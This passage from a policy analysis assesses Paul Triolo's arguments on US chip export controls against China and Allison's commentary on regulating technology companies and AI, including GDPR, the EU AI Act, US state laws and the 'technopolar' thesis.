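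Some of Triolo's predictions about China's chip progress have been too optimistic. In February 2024 he thought it increasingly likely that Huawei would have a full range of largely domestic chips by 2025, but in 2025 its AI chips still depended on foreign supplies. In November 2024 he reported that some industry sources expected trial production with a Chinese EUV machine as early as 2025, though he urged caution. SMIC still relied on DUV for its progress in 2026.

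### The arms-race essay

Triolo has also argued that the controls make the world more dangerous. In January 2025 he and Alvin Wang Graylin published an essay in MIT Technology Review, *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*. According to Longterm Wiki, which keeps a partial copy, they wrote that the gap between leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared" and that having large amounts of computing power no longer gave a lasting advantage. They thought extremists and other bad actors using AI were a greater danger than China, and they wanted the two governments to cooperate on safety.

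In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Triolo wrote that Beijing might act against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI with chips made there. This is a more alarming version of the 2020 report's warning. It depends on leaders in Beijing believing that the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive advantage, but Triolo thought they had probably not worked through that idea.

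The essay's claim about computing power has held up poorly. Chinese models have stayed close to the American ones, but their developers go abroad for Nvidia-class hardware, which they would have less reason to do if computing power mattered as little as the essay suggested.

### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls base their case on computing power, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues is the foundation of America's lead in AI. The paper also argues that Huawei's weak chips are evidence that the controls work. Triolo points to impressive Chinese models and asks what the controls have slowed. On the supporters' view, he should instead compare those models with what the same engineers would have built if they could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

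They also doubt that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, years before the rules against Huawei. Triolo replies that Chinese chip companies largely ignored official targets for domestic production until the controls forced them to change. Naura's recent growth supports him, although he notes that it was already taking business from Western toolmakers before October 2022.

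Later events suggest that loosening the controls wouldn't reverse China's move away from American chips. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that such sales would help Chinese AI companies in the short term but didn't appear to alter China's push to replace American chips. Even if Triolo is right that the controls set off the change in companies' behaviour, he could be wrong that relaxing them would win the customers back.

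Supporters of the controls blame many of the failures on loopholes and smuggling. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* says the rules slowed China, but that Huawei got thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Huawei and Sophgo deny it. SemiAnalysis calls the case a huge failure of enforcement. Triolo instead says the rules are unclear and leave TSMC to work out whether a customer is secretly buying for Huawei. Closer checks on customers would help with the enforcement problem, and clearer rules would help with the one Triolo describes.

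CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that chips are small and easy to hide, while chipmaking machines are heavy and need specialists to install and maintain them. Equipment controls are therefore easier to enforce and more promising than chip controls, but Triolo thinks equipment is also where American companies have suffered most.

Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment at home. This middle position is easier to defend than Triolo's verdict that the policy has failed, because a delay may be worthwhile if the next few years of AI development matter most.

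### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling more chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. The immediate cause was reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese agent who had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) said details of the relationship were unclear. Megaspeed said it took US export control law "extremely seriously".

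The Megaspeed case matters for export controls because of how officials handled it. They were investigating the company for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export control bureau. The department also held back an Entity List designation for months. On 23 November, after the scandal broke, it listed Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia.

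If those reports are right, the department was slow to use powers it already had. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit. The affair weakens any argument that treats the past few years as a fair test of strict controls. It is less relevant to Triolo's complaint about memory chips, where the rules worked as written and he objects to the result.

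Rhodium also estimated how much enforcement could matter. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In the first, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent from the big American cloud providers. In the second, Washington stops smuggling, restricts rentals and withdraws licences for the H200.

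| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Triolo is right that strict controls make China's chip production grow quickly, and that it would grow slowly without them, the table's estimates put the American lead in 2030 at about five times under either policy. Strict controls would give the United States a larger lead until then. The acceleration he fears could therefore cancel their benefit by 2030, but it wouldn't make the American lead smaller than it would be under a looser policy. Lost sales and Chinese retaliation would still count against strict controls, and China's advantage from a stronger chip industry could keep growing after 2030.

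### Failed controls or weak enforcement?

Whether Triolo was right depends partly on where Chinese companies got their computing power. If their best models run on smuggled chips, the problem is enforcement. Renting chips in an overseas data centre was often legal until the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, so that was a gap in the rules. Models trained entirely on Chinese-made chips, at a similar cost to American ones, would be much better evidence that the controls had failed.

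SMIC achieved its 7 nm breakthrough largely with foreign machines it had been able to buy. In mid-2023 it was still asking ASML to speed up deliveries of advanced DUV equipment before new Dutch restrictions took full effect. Better policing of smugglers wouldn't have stopped these purchases, but earlier and broader equipment controls might have. Triolo's argument will be much stronger if SMIC goes on to make 5 nm chips in volume with Chinese tools, but his critics will have the better case if teardowns keep finding TSMC processors and foreign memory inside Huawei's products.

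The new rule could test this if Washington enforces it. Congress has raised the export control bureau's 2026 budget by 23%, including several million dollars for policing chip sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Rhodium's estimates imply that strict enforcement would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from six times China's to twelve times. If the lead doubles and Chinese models fall further behind, weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. If they keep pace despite the larger gap, Triolo and Graylin were more right about computing power than the evidence now suggests.

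## What did Allison argue about regulating technology companies and AI?

Allison seldom recommended a policy when he wrote about regulation. In his columns for GZERO Media between 2018 and 2020, he usually set out two opposing views and asked readers what they thought. He made his firmest public claims in January 2022, when he presented Eurasia Group's argument that the largest technology companies had become rivals to governments.

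### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global sales and covers foreign companies that serve customers in the EU. Shortly before it took effect, Allison explained the law as a European strategy. He argued that European companies could hardly match Google, Facebook, Baidu or Alibaba in talent, money or data, and that a world run on foreign technology might not reflect European values. Europe therefore had reason to concentrate on writing the rules rather than on trying to lead in the technology. But he warned that if compliance cost too much, innovative companies might stop serving Europe and leave it even further behind.

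Other governments did copy the law. Brazil passed a similar one in August 2018, and China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. California and other states wrote their own privacy laws while Congress repeatedly failed to agree on a national one. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a "policy void on privacy" that Washington allowed the EU to fill. Governments that copied the rules didn't always adopt the European values behind them. Beijing borrowed many of the GDPR's provisions but left the Chinese state with broad access to personal data.

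Some companies did stay away, as Allison warned. The *Los Angeles Times* blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect, and Apple kept its main AI features off iPhones in the EU until 2025, citing a different law, the Digital Markets Act. The biggest platforms stayed in Europe. The EU has since decided to compete in AI, and its main goal is to help European companies build cutting-edge models, according to *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Bruegel argues that Europe would gain more from sound regulation and from adopting the best foreign technology, which is close to the strategy Allison described in 2018.

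### Selling AI to the police and the military

In late May 2018 Allison discussed two protests against American companies. A coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union had asked Amazon to stop selling image-recognition software to the police. At Google, a few thousand employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to improve image recognition in drone footage, and a few dozen had reportedly resigned.

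Allison wrote that the three groups that can put serious political pressure on a technology company are governments, the public (as customers and shareholders) and employees. He gave arguments for and against the view that activism would work. Amazon and Google sell to consumers, so bad publicity can hurt them more than it hurts an ordinary defence contractor. On the other hand, few people would stop using Google over the sales, and few employees would give up their salaries and stock options. On the sceptical view, only regulation could stop the sales, and Congress was unlikely to pass it for fear of looking soft on crime or terrorism.

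Google backed out of Maven within weeks. Allison then published two readers' replies. One reader, in Silicon Valley, doubted that many employees would leave over a small part of Google's business. The other argued that if activists held back American AI, China would extend its lead. Allison himself pointed out a weakness in Google's new AI principles, which ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. He wrote that the boundary between causing harm and supporting a military mission is blurry, and that the debate was "far from over".

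He was right about that. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, although Congress hadn't ordered it to. Public pressure could therefore work where the sceptics thought only regulation would. Google's retreat lasted until February 2025, when it removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons.

In 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic, one of its suppliers and the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, writes that the decision raises significant concerns about government power over private business. In his 2018 analysis, Allison treated government as a possible check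 on these sales but didn't consider what a government might do to a supplier that refused.

### Light-touch rules or special ones?

By January 2020 business leaders, including Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, were calling for AI rules too. Allison described two approaches governments could take. They could mostly leave AI alone, enforce existing privacy and safety laws, and encourage voluntary good practice. Or they could write broad rules specifically for AI, on the grounds that years of light regulation had already been disastrous for privacy and that nobody could foresee most of AI's uses. He expected the United States to choose the first approach and noted that some influential Europeans favoured the second.

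He also described a middle course, in which governments avoid overly broad rules but step in where the risks are greatest, such as in facial recognition, finance or healthcare. He didn't say which of the three approaches he preferred.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, resembles the middle course in many ways. It bans a few uses, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, and leaves most other software alone. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. Allison had warned that regulating such a "fuzzily-defined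 technology" would be a massive challenge.

### Who made the American rules?

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

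President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. Allison, by then an adviser at Albright Stonebridge Group, contributed to Triolo and Perera's analysis of it, *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI*. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It also required companies to check and report on customers who might rent enough computing power for a very large training run. Only a handful of American companies were big enough to fall under the testing rule. Triolo and Perera doubted that agencies had the money and staff for their new tasks, and noted that the order had no plan for keeping AI oversight a priority under later presidents.

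That last gap proved decisive when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called the approach behind it "onerous" and recommended withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones.

Congress didn't fill the gap and refused to stop the states from doing so. Supporters of a ban on state AI regulation shortened it from ten years to five, added exceptions and tied it to broadband funding. The Senate still voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill in summer 2025, as LawAI, a legal research institute, recounts. California and New York have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes these state laws as broadly consistent with Biden's approach and the conflict with Washington as unresolved.

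Colorado's AI Act is an example of that conflict. It covered everyday decisions such as hiring and lending, so it was closer than the Californian law to the special rules Allison had described. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days after that, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. State lawmakers have since advanced a narrower replacement.

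Allison's 2020 forecast was right about Congress and mostly right about the White House, but he didn't foresee that states would write the binding safety rules that the federal government wouldn't.

Allison has continued to write about these questions at his own firm, Minerva. He writes its weekly newsletter, *Inferences*, with Luke Gbedemah and Vincent Carchidi, according to Reletter's listing, *Inferences by Minerva Technology Futures*. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop also lists him as an author, and CEPA says he has contributed to the Wilson Center's AI Policy Lab.

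The 2024 headlines in Minerva Technology Futures' *Sitemap* cover several of Allison's older subjects. One says the EU's "innovation deficit may be getting worse", and another is about a possible European advantage in AI. A third, "Catch 10^25", is about the debate over open-source models. The number matches a threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

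According to another headline, AI policy was moving from "safety" to "science and solutions". Within about a year, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name. Because the newsletter had three writers, its headlines are better evidence of the firm's interests than of Allison's opinions.

### A global referee

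Bremmer, Eurasia Group's founder, proposed two new international bodies in November 2019, and Allison wrote a column about them. The first would assess how well the world was managing data and AI, as the UN's climate panel assesses climate science. The second, a World Data Organization modelled on the World Trade Organization, would set and enforce rules on privacy and digital trade among countries that support an open internet.

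Allison endorsed the need for "new approaches" and called new institutions one possible solution. He thought shared rules could make the world safer and preserve cooperation between countries, but he raised two problems. Western governments disagreed about how to weigh Silicon Valley's profits against users' privacy. It was also hard to decide whether to include China, because membership of the World Trade Organization had only partly opened its economy, but leaving it out of a new body might deepen the split that the body was meant to prevent.

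In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which corresponds to the first half of the plan. An advisory body that included Bremmer had recommended the panel the year before. Like-minded countries have not formed the data club. China has launched WAICO without the major Western democracies, so the split Allison feared has happened anyway.

### The technopolar world

Bremmer (2021), in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, introduced the word "technopolar" for a world in which large technology companies are geopolitical actors. He developed the idea in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Eurasia Group then ranked it the second-biggest risk of 2022 in a report by Bremmer and the firm's chairman, Cliff Kupchan. Allison explained and defended Bremmer's argument in public weeks before he left the firm.

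Eurasia Group's *Technopolar World* (2022) starts from the claim that a few companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. They write the algorithms that determine what people see and enforce their own rules. For example, a social network can silence a politician without asking a court. The companies govern this space poorly because they lack the capacity and the interest, and because good government doesn't fit their business model. Eurasia Group compared them to developing countries that have grown faster than their institutions.

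Governments want control back, but Allison argued that they were regulating only the most superficial levels of technology companies' power, according to GZERO Media's *Top Risks 2022*. A law can punish a platform for leaving illegal posts online, but the platform's engineers still decide how the ranking system works. In a video for GZERO Media, Allison called the struggle for control of cyberspace "the heart of the risk" and said that it feeds disinformation, US–China competition and disputes over privacy. In Eurasia Group's view, China faced the same problem because the Communist Party needed companies such as Alibaba for economic growth even as it cracked down on them.

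At the end of 2022 the firm's media arm reviewed the whole list, in GZERO Media's *A look back at “Top Risks 2022”*, but gave no verdict on this risk. Several of the predictions can be checked:

| Prediction for 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The EU will pass laws to curb big technology companies | Correct: it adopted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act |
| Regulation and antitrust cases won't threaten the companies' profits or influence soon | Mostly correct: a US judge found in 2024 that Google had an illegal search monopoly, but declined in 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser |
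| People will spend much of their time online in the "metaverse", an immersive version of the web | Wrong |
| The United States and Europe will fail to find common ground on data privacy, AI and cybersecurity | Partly wrong: they agreed in principle on data transfers in March 2022 |
| Disruption to chip supply chains will intensify | Correct for China, after Washington extended its export controls in October |
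| Disinformation before the midterms will further undermine faith in democracy | Unclear; GZERO Media conceded that voters rejected more election deniers at state level than the firm had expected |

The chip prediction came true because of a government's decision, which fits poorly with a thesis about the power of companies. Apple provided better support in 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales in 2022, an effect few privacy regulators have matched.

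### Do companies really rival states?

Political scientists objected to the thesis almost at once. Stephen Walt of Harvard, excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), argued that companies depend on rules that governments make and enforce, and that only states can legitimately use force. Huawei suddenly couldn't get chips because a government had blocked the sales. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* adds that governments can break up companies, which have no such power over governments.

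Drezner made a similar case in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, using news from late 2022. The US government imposed new chip controls even though they hurt Apple and Intel. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had to accept EU rules to run it in Europe. Drezner concluded that people underestimate how much capital depends on the state.

Bremmer's best counterexample is also about Musk. In 2022 Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites, but he later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, his 2025 summary of a follow-up essay in *Foreign Affairs* revisiting his predictions, Bremmer presents this as one businessman making a decision that normally belongs to presidents and defence ministers. Walt's argument doesn't really answer this, because even if a government can eventually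 overrule a company, it may not do so in time for an army that needs the service immediately.

Even so, Bremmer now accepted that governments had taken back control through export bans and industrial policy, although Eurasia Group had written in January 2022 that states "will fail to halt this trend". He also accepted that companies close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, were doing better than those that relied on open markets. He described a hybrid world in which technology leaders were gaining influence inside the American government, while the Chinese state was firmly in charge of its companies.

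Bremmer's evidence for the American half of his argument was soon out of date. He pointed to Musk's "sweeping authority over the federal government", but Musk left his government post within weeks and quarrelled with Trump, who threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

The thesis also affects how governments should write AI rules. In August 2023, after Allison had left, Eurasia Group argued that effective regulation would require giving large technology companies a formal role in making the rules. That conclusion doesn't follow from the companies' power. Regulators need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can demand information and run tests without giving them a share in the decision. The recommendation would also suit any large technology company that buys political advice from firms like Eurasia Group.

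Events in June 2026 tested both sides of the argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Anthropic couldn't tell American users from others, so it blocked public access worldwide, according to *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic negotiated new cybersecurity safeguards and testing procedures with federal agencies.

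A state that can take a company's main products off the market in a day is the stronger party, and this was far from the light touch Allison had expected of Washington in 2020. But officials still needed Anthropic to work out the safeguards with them. Weymouth describes this kind of mutual dependence in *Digital Disintegration*, where he argues that states are reasserting control over AI because a few companies hold so much power over what goes into it.

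The decision also cut off Europeans, who had no part in it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that French and Dutch politicians responded by calling for "AI sovereignty". In 2018 Allison had said that Europe might shape the rules for technology it didn't make. EU rules could bind Anthropic when it sold in Europe, but the EU couldn't force the US government to allow those sales.
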